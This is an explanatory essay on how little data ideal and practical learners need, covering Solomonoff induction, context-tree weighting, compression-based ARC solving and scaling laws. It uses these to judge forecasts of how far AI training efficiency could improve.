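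Finzi and colleagues apply epiplexity to simulated systems and real data. Simulations of cellular automata and of the Lorenz equations, a simple model of chaotic motion, can produce both apparent randomness and structure that a network can learn. Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are essentially the same whichever part of the data comes first, but earlier research found that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. Finzi and colleagues find that with some orderings, a network has a higher training loss but learns more structure and performs better on different tasks. They also report that estimated epiplexity correlates with performance on later tasks, which helps explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images.

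These results are evidence that epiplexity can help people choose training data, but they do not show how much data a task requires. Finzi and colleagues caution that the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to a particular task. The estimate from the loss curve also depends on the network and how it was trained, so a better learning algorithm might find structure in data that now looks random.

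K(μ) bounds the regret of Solomonoff induction, but the Game of Life and the pseudorandom generator show that it does not bound the regret of a fast learner. A short description of the source therefore does not guarantee that a practical system can learn from few examples.

### Data as a way to save time

Achille and Soatto go further and argue that, for some tasks, saving time is the only purpose of learning. They consider problems with a reliable checker, such as proving a theorem with proof-checking software or writing code to pass a set of tests. A system with unlimited time could solve these without any training by trying every possible answer, so data can make it faster but not more accurate.

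Their main theorem is that the base-2 logarithm of the largest possible speed-up from training equals the algorithmic mutual information, in bits, between the training data and the solution. Each bit of information the data provide about the solution can therefore halve the search time. Levin search would take 40 billion years to find the 100-bit program, but if the training data supply 60 of those bits, perhaps as subroutines that the program can reuse, the search takes about one second.

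A second theorem limits the logarithm of the speed-up to K(q), the description length of the process q that generates the data and the tasks. If K(q) is ten bits, training can make the solver at most 1,024 times faster. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the source is complex. A simple source needs little help from data because a search through all ten-bit programs is short, so their conclusion need not conflict with the usual preference for simple explanations.

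They also estimate how the speed-up grows with the amount of training data. This requires a version of Hilberg's law, a conjecture that the information two long texts share grows as a power β of their length, with β between 0 and 1. For a solution that takes T steps of reasoning and training data of n tokens, the logarithm of the speed-up is then

T^β − βT / n^(1−β).

With T = 10,000 and β = 1/2 (chosen for illustration), the formula gives 95 for a million training tokens and 99.5 for 100 million. The value can never exceed 100. If the logarithm is in base 2, this hundredfold increase in data makes the solver about 23 times faster. The formula assumes that the system extracts all the useful information from its data, so it gives the best possible case.

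The theory applies only when checking an answer takes little compute. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty that a system can reduce only by learning from data.

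## How close built systems come to the ideals

At least one ideal learner can run on an ordinary computer. Context-tree weighting (CTW), a compression method that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, computes an exact Bayes mixture over an enormous list of models. Each model predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and the number of bits it uses can depend on their values. For example, one model might use only the last bit when that bit is a 1, and the last two bits when it is a 0. This model is a tree with three end points, each with its own probability that the next bit is a 1.

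If the trees may look back at most 24 bits, the number of different trees has almost three million digits. CTW never lists them. For each string s of recent bits, let E(s) be the probability that the coin estimate (heads + 1/2)/(tosses + 1) gives to all the bits that have followed s so far. CTW then calculates

P(s) = ½ E(s) + ½ P(s₀) P(s₁),

where s₀ and s₁ are s with a 0 or a 1 added at the front, so they reach one bit further into the past. The first term covers all the trees that stop at s, and the second covers those that look further. At the maximum depth, P(s) is simply E(s). A new bit changes only 25 of these values, one for each length from 0 to 24.

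Suppose the true source uses exactly the last two bits, so there are four probabilities to learn. After 256 bits, CTW has lost at most about 23 bits more than a predictor that knows the source, with seven for identifying the tree and 16 for learning the probabilities. But CTW has this kind of guarantee only for sources with a short memory. Consider a sequence where each run of zeros between ones is one longer than the last. Once the runs are longer than 24 zeros, the 24 bits CTW uses as context are all zeros before each 1, so it cannot predict when the 1 will come, although a short program can.

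### Networks trained to imitate a mixture

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used context tree weighting (CTW) to test whether a neural network can learn to predict like a Bayes mixture. They drew random trees, generated a sequence from each and trained networks to predict the next bit. The Bayes mixture has the lowest average log loss on such data, so a network can reach that minimum only by making the same predictions.

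On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time) had about the same average regret as context tree weighting (CTW). CTW is the exact optimum here, so this comparison directly measures how far the networks are from an ideal.

The network's efficiency on a new sequence came after 500,000 training steps with 128 sequences each, a total of 64 million sequences containing about 16 billion bits. CTW needs no training because its designers built the prior into its formula. The formula also works for sequences of any length, but the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, four times as long as those in training. The LSTMs did better at that length.

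Grau-Moya and colleagues then replaced the trees with random programs for a simple universal computer with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. This procedure would produce Solomonoff induction if program length, running time and training data were unlimited and the network could represent the result. Under the limits they used, the target is a mixture of short, fast programs.

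No one can calculate how well Solomonoff induction would do on this data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss. They took the program that generated each sequence, removed redundant instructions and calculated the bound from the prior probability of the shortened program. All the networks beat this bound, although they had no access to the programs. The bound is loose because other programs print the same sequence and add to its probability. Suppose the bound is 60 bits and a network loses 45 bits on average. Solomonoff induction might lose 44 bits or 20, so we can't tell from the bound how much the network could still improve.

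The networks trained on random programs also did better than random guessing on some tasks they were not trained on. Transformers showed a small gain in accuracy on algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks learned reusable patterns, but say they cannot guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

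TabPFN applies the same method to small tables, such as a list of patients with a diagnosis for each. Its designers trained a transformer on a very large number of synthetic tables generated by random rules. Given a new table with some labels missing, the network predicts them in a single pass, without further training. Its ideal is the Bayes-optimal learner for the synthetic tables. TabPFN can learn from few rows if real tables resemble the synthetic ones. If they don't, its prior is wrong and its predictions are less accurate. Outperforming other methods is evidence that TabPFN is useful, but it doesn't establish how close TabPFN is to the optimum, because exact Bayesian prediction is infeasible for such a broad family of rules.

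### Good averages and bad exceptions

A network that nearly matches a mixture on average can still predict badly on some sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how badly. They use η (eta) for the number of bits by which the network's expected total log loss exceeds that of the mixture. For a source with prior weight w, the network's total expected squared error is then at most about

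1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w).

The table compares this with the bound for the exact mixture when η is only 0.01 bits.

| Prior weight of the source | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 | 22 |
| About 1 in a million | 13.9 | 11,500 |
| About 1 in a billion | 20.8 | 11.8 million |

A simple example proves that such failures are possible. If a sequence's opening has a probability of only one in a billion under the mixture, a network could give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next ten million symbols, and its average loss would rise by only about 0.01 bits. Yet on the one source that always begins this way, the network would learn nothing during those ten million symbols. Li and Teng prove that for Solomonoff's mixture, infinitely many sources allow errors as large as the bound, apart from a constant factor.

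If we average over sources in proportion to their prior weights, the network's extra error is only of the order of η. A deployed system falls between these cases. When no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the extra error is at most of the order of log C + Cη. With C = 1,000 and η = 0.01, this bound is about 20. Li and Teng see this as a reason to create more training data for rare but important tasks.

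Their theorem doesn't show that real networks fail in this way, but the match with CTW can't rule out such failures, since 6,000 sequences drawn from the training distribution would almost never include a one-in-a-billion source.

### Searching for programs worth learning from

Training on random programs is inefficient because few of them print anything interesting. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead train a generator network to write the programs and a learner network to predict their output. Both networks start with random weights.

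The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can make its output hard to predict by adding random bytes. They settled on rewarding programs whose output would move the learner's weights in the direction that training has already been moving them. Noise receives little reward because its effects on the weights tend to cancel out. Sequences that the learner has already mastered also receive little reward.

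By round 512 of training, the generator had written a program for the Fibonacci numbers modulo 256. Cowsik and colleagues found no such program among 164 million drawn from a fixed prior favouring short programs, and they estimate that random drawing would have taken more than 53,000 rounds to produce one.

They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA, without training it on any of them. (They did use its loss on text and DNA to choose training settings, so a little information about natural data leaked in.) The loss L fell with the amount of computation C approximately as

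L = E + A·C^(−b).

For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25 per cent of the loss above the floor E. Training on the fixed prior improved much more slowly. Training on artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

Cowsik and colleagues note that published values of the exponent b for models trained directly on text are similar or lower, between 0.048 and 0.099. These values do not show that self-play can replace text, because b describes how quickly the loss approaches its floor, and the floor is higher for a model that has never seen text. Self-play can teach a model to notice repetition or nesting, but it cannot teach facts such as a person's birthday. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts contingent information and agree that a model has to get them from the world.

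The learner also became able to infer new rules from examples in its input. On addition, it needed about four examples to get the last four binary digits right and about eight to get the first four right. Each answer is one byte, so it supplies at most eight bits of information about the rule. If addition were one of 65,536 equally likely rules, identifying it would take 16 bits, so the counting limit would be two examples.

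Cowsik and colleagues tested whether self-play reduces the natural data a model needs. They continued training a self-play model with 24.4 million parameters on natural data and compared it with the same network started from random weights. The self-play model finished training on sound recordings after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million (35 per cent fewer), and on images after 421 million instead of 588 million (28 per cent fewer).

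However, both models trained on the same recordings and images, about 150 million tokens of each, and went through them several times. The self-play model therefore needed fewer passes over the data, but the experiment did not show that it needed fewer recordings. Its advantage in loss had also shrunk considerably by the end, and the comparison does not count the computation used for self-play. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would help a large language model.

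### Compressing one puzzle at a time

Researchers have also tried to make networks approximate minimum description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal training objectives exist for transformers. Minimising such an objective compresses any data set as well as possible, up to an additive constant, as the limits on the model's resources grow. The theorem applies to the minimum, which the paper warns may be hard to reach. Li and colleagues showed that a search that keeps missing the minimum by a fixed percentage may never settle on the right model.

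Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve the puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark by compression. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Their system, CompressARC, learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve.

For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with a network of 76,000 random weights and trains it for about 20 minutes to describe the puzzle in as few bits as possible. The network turns a set of numbers into coloured grids. One part of the loss measures the information in these numbers, and the other counts the bits needed to correct the network's output where it differs from the known grids. The loss doesn't count corrections to the missing grid, so the network can fill it in any way, and its output there becomes its answer.

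In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre. Liao and Gu found that, after training, the numbers encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching four colours to four directions. This is close to how a person would state the rule. In some repeat runs, though, the network lost part of this information during training and typically never found the answer.

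CompressARC solved 80 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or 20 per cent. A standard image network trained only on the example pairs of each puzzle solved three. This is a large gain from very little data, but the two systems differ in design as well as in objective. Liao and Gu designed CompressARC to treat all colours, rotations and reflections alike by default, and they used the benchmark's training puzzles to refine its layers. They therefore supplied some of the information that would otherwise have to come from examples. A brute-force search through possible rules, also without training data, solved 40 per cent of a different set of puzzles.

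CompressARC is also only loosely an MDL learner. Its loss leaves out the network's weights, although CompressARC fits them afresh to every puzzle. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 1.2 million bits, while listing the colour of every cell in a full 30 × 30 grid, with ten possible colours, takes about 3,000 bits. If the loss counted the weights at that rate, listing the cells would give the shortest description.

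Large language models have since nearly solved this benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model scored 97.5 per cent. Such models first learn from vast amounts of other data, so their scores are weak evidence of how little data would be enough.

### Getting more from the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) made the best measurements of how much less data language models need when they are trained better. They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text but allowed as much computation as would help. The standard approach is to repeat the data and enlarge the model, but beyond a certain point both made predictions on new text worse, because the models began to fit chance patterns in the training text.

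Kim and colleagues first increased weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Larger models then kept improving. Next they trained several models separately and combined their predictions. To express the gain as a saving in data, they estimated how much text the standard approach would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Data saving of the best model trained | Data saving at the estimated limit | Lowest loss (estimated) |
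|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times | 3.43 |
| Weight decay and combined models | 3.75 times | 5.17 times | 3.17 |

The standard method gets worse once models become too large, so its loss of 3.75 is for the best model size and settings that Kim and colleagues found. In the other two rows, the last two columns are extrapolated to infinitely large models and, in the last row, to infinitely many of them. The factor of 3.75, or 0.57 orders of magnitude, is for five models of 1.4 billion parameters each that Kim and colleagues actually trained. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 200 million tokens would have only 10 million parameters, so the five models together are 700 times the usual size.

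A single model can keep much of the gain from combining several. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters each generate text, then trained one model of the same size on a mix of the generated and original text. This model kept 83 per cent of the improvement from combining the eight.

These two changes partly resemble the ideals in earlier sections. Weight decay penalises some complicated solutions, as MDL does, and combining models is closer to a Bayes mixture than choosing one model is. But a Bayes mixture weights its members by how well they have predicted and averages their probabilities, whereas Kim and colleagues weight all models equally and average the logarithms of the probabilities. If there are only two possible symbols, and one model gives the first a probability of 99 per cent while another gives it 50 per cent, an equally weighted mixture gives it about 75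 per cent and their method gives it about 91 per cent. The regret bound for mixtures therefore does not apply, and the savings are known only from the experiment.

The largest data saving Kim and colleagues report is 17.5 times, for additional training in mathematics. Eight combined models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. But Kim and colleagues had tuned the settings for their models, while the single model used settings from earlier work. With 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size alone raised the average score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. All these models started from Llama 3.2, which had already learned from a great deal of text, so the saving applies only to the additional data.

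Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict a roughly constant saving at any data set size. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 9,000 times as many, so this prediction is uncertain.

The same curves give a rough estimate of the loss with unlimited data, between 1.89 and 1.96. The best method with 200 million tokens reaches 3.17. If the fits are right, more than a third of that loss still comes from the shortage of data. A Bayes-optimal learner with a good prior for language would remove some of this excess, but nobody knows how much.

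### Whether networks prefer simple functions

Networks with far more weights than training examples can fit the examples in countless ways, yet they often predict new cases well. One explanation is that they have a built-in bias toward simple functions. For example, suppose a perceptron has seven inputs that are each 0 or 1, and each of its weights is equally likely to be positive or negative. It outputs "no" for all 128 possible inputs whenever all seven weights are negative, which happens with probability 1/128. If coin tosses determined the outputs instead, the chance of all 128 being "no" would be about one in 3 × 10^38.

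A perceptron can compute only a small fraction of all functions, so this example does not show what happens in networks that can compute nearly anything. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite several works, including *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) by Chris Mingard and colleagues, for the claim that networks favour simple functions before any training. They describe this bias as compatible with Kolmogorov complexity.

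A preference for simple functions has to be very strong to help. There can be about 2^100 times as many functions with 200-bit descriptions as with 100-bit ones, so a network that made each simple function a million times as likely as each complex one would still almost always pick a complex one. Solomonoff's prior is strong enough because it halves a function's weight for each additional bit.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce a strong bias. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. If we pick weights at random until a wide network fits the data, it will therefore probably behave like a narrow one. This could greatly reduce the data needed. For 1 per cent error, the Occam bound requires about 1.1 million examples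 if the rule fits in a network with 1,000 16-bit weights, but 1.1 billion if we have to count a million such weights.

A narrow network differs from a short program. A short program can calculate the billionth digit of π by repeating a few instructions many times, which a small network without loops cannot do. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the bias extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training methods. They also mention a theoretical link between the size of the weights in one type of network and the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is not yet clear whether ordinary training keeps the relevant measure of weight size small.

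Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They point out that language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which some researchers have compared to Bayesian inference and even to Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest the same interpretation.

The comparison is reasonable as an analogy, but learning from a prompt is weak evidence for it. Any good adaptive compressor predicts better as it sees more of a sequence, including context tree weighting, which can't learn to count a long run of zeros. A stronger test would measure a model's regret against a known optimum on many kinds of source, including rare ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this for sources with a short memory. Their transformers had low regret at the sequence length used in training, but not at four times that length.

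Even training on the right data does not guarantee that a network will generalise. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their No Free Lunch argument here too, since a network can fit every training sequence and still produce any output on new ones. If it does generalise, its architecture or training method must be part of the reason, so the question of which functions networks tend to learn arises again.

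Kim and colleagues found that their five combined models needed less than a third as much text as the standard method. That result does not depend on whether language models have anything in common with Solomonoff induction. Even if the analogy is correct, we can't use it to predict how much further the amount of text could fall.

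## What the ideals add to estimates of software headroom

The data savings measured so far are small compared with the gains that some forecasters expect. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI systems can first take over all AI research, better software could still raise training efficiency by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit.

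Their forecast speed-up lasts longer if the limit is further away. With their median values, doubling cumulative research effort initially doubles software quality 1.2 times. This return falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the limit, and progress accelerates only while the return is above 1. Progress therefore starts to slow one sixth of the way to the limit, which is after one order of magnitude of improvement if the limit is 6 away and after 2.7 if it is 16 away.

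### Seven guesses beyond human learning

The first part of the estimate is the gap in compute between AI training and human learning. Davidson and Houlden assume a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). In what they call a very toy calculation, they assume that training the AI takes 10^28. The gap is four orders of magnitude, but they give a range of two to six because both numbers are uncertain.

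The second part is how far learning could improve beyond the human brain. It is the product of seven guesses.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a learner of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
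| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the lower guesses gives about 7,300 and multiplying the upper ones gives about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden find the top of this range extremely high and suspect they have counted some gains twice, so they lower it to 10 orders of magnitude, a reduction by a factor of 10,000. They don't adjust the lower end, although double counting would affect it too.

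Multiplying all the highest guesses together also exaggerates the spread. If the seven gains were independent and each was uniformly distributed over its range on a logarithmic scale, the total would have a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2 orders of magnitude. This narrower range would still depend on the same guesses.

Forethought's rounder figure of about 12 orders of magnitude adds the same 4 to 10 to a gap of 5, so it is not an independent check. The gap comes from assuming that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. In both calculations, using 100 times as much compute to train the same AI would raise the estimated headroom by two orders of magnitude, even though no better algorithm had become possible.

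Both figures measure training compute, and using less compute can require more examples. The largest of the seven guesses is an example. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the brain has about 10^14 synapses but processes only about 10^9 data points, one a second for 30 years. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a DeepMind language model, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude (about 30,000 times) less compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this model would have about 500 million parameters and need about 10 billion data points, ten times as many as the brain.

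Neither calculation uses a theorem about ideal learners. Davidson and Houlden come closest when they remark that the brain's learning algorithm can't be longer than about 10^9 bits, because the genome has to encode it. They use this to suggest that AI could write more complicated algorithms, not to calculate how much data a learner needs.

### Children, spiders and squirrels

Some researchers infer large headroom from what animals and people can do. *Headroom for AI development*, by John Langford, Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb, estimates that a child learns language from about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used to train a large language model. It also describes the Portia spider, which has a brain a million times smaller than a human's but can plan a route to its prey and stay on that route for as long as an hour. A squirrel can find the nuts it buried after months of other experience that today's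 methods might represent as billions of visual tokens.

In each of these examples, an observed amount of some resource was enough, but the resource differs. The spider is evidence that a small network can plan, and the squirrel is evidence that memory can take few resources. Neither example shows how many examples a learner needs, since evolution may have supplied much of the skill. Only the child's language learning directly concerns the amount of data.

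Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks argues that an efficient learning algorithm developed by automated researchers on digital tasks would probably work on real-world tasks too. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero can master both games. The essay lists four ways to reach human sample efficiency: better training from scratch, better learning within the prompt, synthetic data and entirely new paradigms. Forethought is unsure whether the first would be enough but expects some combination to work. This is plausible, but it rests on several promising research directions, and the essay does not estimate how far any of them could go.

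The sceptics disagree with one another as much as with the optimists. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software-only explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their own figure far exceeds any gain on record. The largest they mention is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. The recent trend is also uncertain, since Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

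Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) questions whether training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. Patel thinks more and better data explain most of the progress. As evidence, he points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by querying a public model, but they can't copy training tricks that way. His argument is a good reason not to extrapolate past software gains to future data savings. It doesn't imply that the headroom is small, and Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from today's models.

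In a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, Knoche argues that most of the gap in sample efficiency between people and AI disappears on closer inspection. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has had nearly two decades of other experience, which a newly initialised network lacks, so the size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts as experience.

| Comparison | Human data | AI data | AI data divided by human data |
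|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, language | 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | Close to a million |
| *Headroom for AI development*, language | 1 billion tokens by age 31 | About 10 trillion tokens | 10,000 |
| *Headroom for AI development*, all senses | 1 trillion tokens by age 31 | About 10 trillion tokens | 10 |
| Knoche, vision compared with text | 2.4 × 10^15 bits by age 12 | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | 1/15 |

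The last row would eliminate the gap. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who replied to the essay, objects that people born blind or deafblind are about as intelligent as anyone else, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes human learning work. Patel makes the same point. This is a strong objection to counting every bit from the retina, but it doesn't settle how much touch and movement contribute.

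Knoche also argues that the known ways of closing the remaining gap, such as letting a system practise inside a learned simulation of the world, reduce the number of examples needed but use more compute. If so, a learner could match human sample efficiency without any of the compute savings that headroom estimates count. Byrnes disagrees and has guessed that a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train human-level AI from scratch. Knoche thinks one card would fall short by at least a factor of 1,000.

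### Whether the genome is too small to matter

Evolution might explain the gap if people inherit a good prior. Both Patel and *Headroom for AI development* reply that the genome is too small to hold one. *Headroom for AI development* estimates that at most 3.5 million bits of DNA can be specific to language, and that about 2 billion bits relate to the brain at all. A large language model has far more parameters than either figure.

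According to the theory of ideal learners, this reply is flawed because a prior doesn't have to contain what the learner will eventually know. In the example of a perceptron with 1,000 inputs, a learner that knew that only one input mattered, a fact that takes one sentence to state, needed about 20 examples instead of 44,000. A small genome rules out inherited knowledge of vocabulary or world history, but not an inherited bias that reduces the data needed by several orders of magnitude. Patel allows for this when he suggests that evolution may have found the right settings and objectives for learning.

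The comparison with humans proves less if much of their sample efficiency comes from an inherited bias. AI developers would then have to find an equally good bias, and no theorem establishes how long that search would take, even if the bias has a short description.

### A limit that must exist

Eth and Davidson argue for a limit without relying on human learning. A fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite, though enormous, number of algorithms, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others. They add that the first AI able to automate research is unlikely to be close to this limit, because humans are probably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent one possible, and because people differ widely in ability.

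The finite list also gives a regret bound, but it is too loose to be useful. Suppose a data centre has 10^17 bits of memory. It can hold at most 2^(10^17) different combinations of programs and data, so an equally weighted mixture of them all has a regret of at most 10^17 bits against the best. Even at 16 bits per token, 15 trillion tokens contain only 2.4 × 10^14 bits, so the bound is consistent with the mixture learning nothing from them. Finiteness proves that software progress must end somewhere, but it doesn't show whether the limit is one order of magnitude away or a thousand.

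### What a derivation would need

To derive headroom from the theory, a forecaster would need four quantities:

- K, the number of bits needed to describe the target predictor, given existing knowledge;
- ε, the excess loss that the forecaster will tolerate, in bits per token;
- b, the number of useful bits that each token can supply; and
- the amount of compute the learner may use.

The first three give a range. If a Bayes mixture gives the target a weight of 2^(−K), its regret is at most K bits, so its average excess loss falls to ε after at most

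K/ε tokens.

If the learner has to get all K bits from the data, the counting limit also requires at least

K/b tokens.

To calculate the saving from these numbers, we need to know how many tokens ordinary training takes to reach the same loss, which we can estimate from scaling laws.

### The price of learning in a scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced the Chinchilla law in 2022, fitted the final loss of many language models with the formula

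L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The last term is the extra loss due to limited data, and it shrinks as D grows. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fitted constants in 2024, changing B from 410.7 to 2,085 and β from 0.28 to 0.366.

Adding up the last term over all the tokens, from the first to the D-th, gives the total excess loss while learning:

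∫ B·t^(−β) dt = B·D^(1−β) / (1−β).

The average excess is therefore the final excess divided by 1−β. The table applies this formula to 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 3, and converts the results from nats to bits.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Excess per token at the end of training | 0.12 bits | 0.046 bits |
| Average excess per token while learning | 0.17 bits | 0.072 bits |
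| Total excess | 2.5 trillion bits | 1.1 trillion bits |

Both fits come from much smaller training runs, so these figures are extrapolations. The formula gives the loss at the end of a complete run of D tokens. A model that has seen D tokens of a longer run usually does worse, so the actual total is probably higher.

The total is an estimate of the network's regret relative to a network of the same size trained on unlimited text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this regret is only 2 to 6 per cent of the log loss summed over the 15 trillion tokens. A learner that started with the unlimited-data network could save no more than this.

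The total describes one family of networks and one way of training them, so it doesn't bound an ideal learner's regret from above or below. A better learner could have far smaller regret. The constant E is where the fitted curve levels off for these networks, not the entropy of human language, and another architecture might go below it.

The loss curve gives an upper estimate of how much the network has learned. With predict-as-you-go coding, describing the trained network takes at most 390 or 710 billion bits on average, depending on the fit. Storing 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits, so for that model the stored file gives a smaller upper bound on K. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the file would take 6.4 trillion bits, so the loss curve would give the smaller bound.

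The formula can also help test whether size alone could account for human sample efficiency. Knoche suggests that the brain needs less data partly because it has so many synapses. Patel replies that under the Chinchilla law, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. The fitted constants support his estimate. When a model divides its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the parameter and data terms of the loss are nearly equal. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.8 times its size under the original fit, or 2.1 times under the corrected fit, without raising the loss. This allows a 9-fold reduction in data under the original fit and a 7-fold reduction under the corrected one. Both reductions are less than one order of magnitude, while the gap in language tokens is four to six orders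 of magnitude.

### From bits to tokens

The table below estimates the possible savings for a learner that must come within 0.05 bits per token of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Ordinary training gets that close after about 2 trillion tokens, according to the corrected fit. The limit in the last two columns assumes that the learner must acquire all K bits from text and gets at most 3 bits from each token.

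| K in bits | Tokens that are enough | Guaranteed saving | Fewest possible tokens | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 billion (the stored file) | 2.6 trillion | None | 43 billion | 47 times |
| 29 billion (3.6 bits per parameter) | 580 billion | 3.4 times | 9.7 billion | 210 times |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 100 times | 330 million | 6,000 times |
| 1 million | 20 million | 100,000 times | 330,000 | 6 million times |

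Only the first row has a known K. A mixture of all settings of the 16-bit weights must include the trained model, so the guarantee holds, but ordinary training already does better than it guarantees. By the original fit, however, ordinary training needs 4.4 trillion tokens and the guaranteed saving is 1.7 times. The second row uses the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, but no one has shown that a code fixed in advance could describe the trained model in 29 billion bits. The last two rows are hypothetical.

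Within each row, the two bounds differ by a factor of 60. K is uncertain by a much larger factor, so a forecaster could obtain almost any headroom figure by choosing K. Only an upper bound on K can be measured.

Existing knowledge makes the problem worse. If a system's trained weights are already public, K is close to zero and a learner needs almost no new text, so the saving is huge but trivial. Forecasters want to know the saving for a system far better than any existing one, but there are no weights to measure for such a system.

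The genome limits the length of the brain's learning algorithm, so it might help bound an ideal learner's regret against a human learner. Suppose we could run a genome as a program, with the body and its surroundings supplied as background knowledge. A mixture of all such programs would have a regret of at most 2 billion bits against a human learner. Patel thinks a person hears and reads 200 million tokens by adulthood, so the bound would be 10 bits per token, which is too loose to be useful. If only the 3.5 million bits specific to language were unknown, the bound would be less than 0.02 bits per token, and the mixture would learn almost as well as a person. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on which of these two published figures for the inherited information is used.

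None of these calculations includes the fourth quantity, compute. In its plain form, the mixture in the first row would have to run 2^(128 billion) networks. The theory has no general formula for how K/ε grows when the learner's compute is realistic. In the example of the pseudorandom generator, the fast learner needed about 33,000 times as much data as the ideal one. Nobody knows whether the corresponding factor for language is closer to 33,000 or to 1.

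### Should ideal learners inform forecasts?

Forecasters can already use necessity bounds for narrow questions. In the example of the 1,000 genes, automated researchers would need at least 19 experiments however fast they thought. Anyone who forecasts that AI will quickly transform some branch of biology should therefore state how many measurements the transformation requires and how long each takes.

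The same method can test claims about jobs. Forethought suggests that if 1,000 people recorded their work, AI would have 300 years of experience within four months. If workers in a job found out only once a month whether they had succeeded, those recordings would contain about 4,000 results. If each result is a pass or a fail, the results supply at most 4,000 bits about what leads to success. The recordings contain far more information about how people do the work, so an AI could probably learn to imitate them, but learning to do much better might take longer.

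Such bounds require a known set of possibilities and a known amount of noise, and general research ability has neither. Background knowledge also lowers the minimum by shrinking the set of possibilities. For example, a biologist who already suspects ten of the 1,000 genes needs fewer experiments. The bounds therefore can't establish total headroom, but a forecast about a particular field still has to state its assumptions.

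The more ambitious argument for using ideal learners is that they define an endpoint without reference to biology. Ebtekar and colleagues' floor on log loss applies even to methods nobody has imagined, while Davidson and Houlden's list of seven guesses includes only the improvements they thought of. But nobody can compute the floor, so forecasters can't use it as a number.

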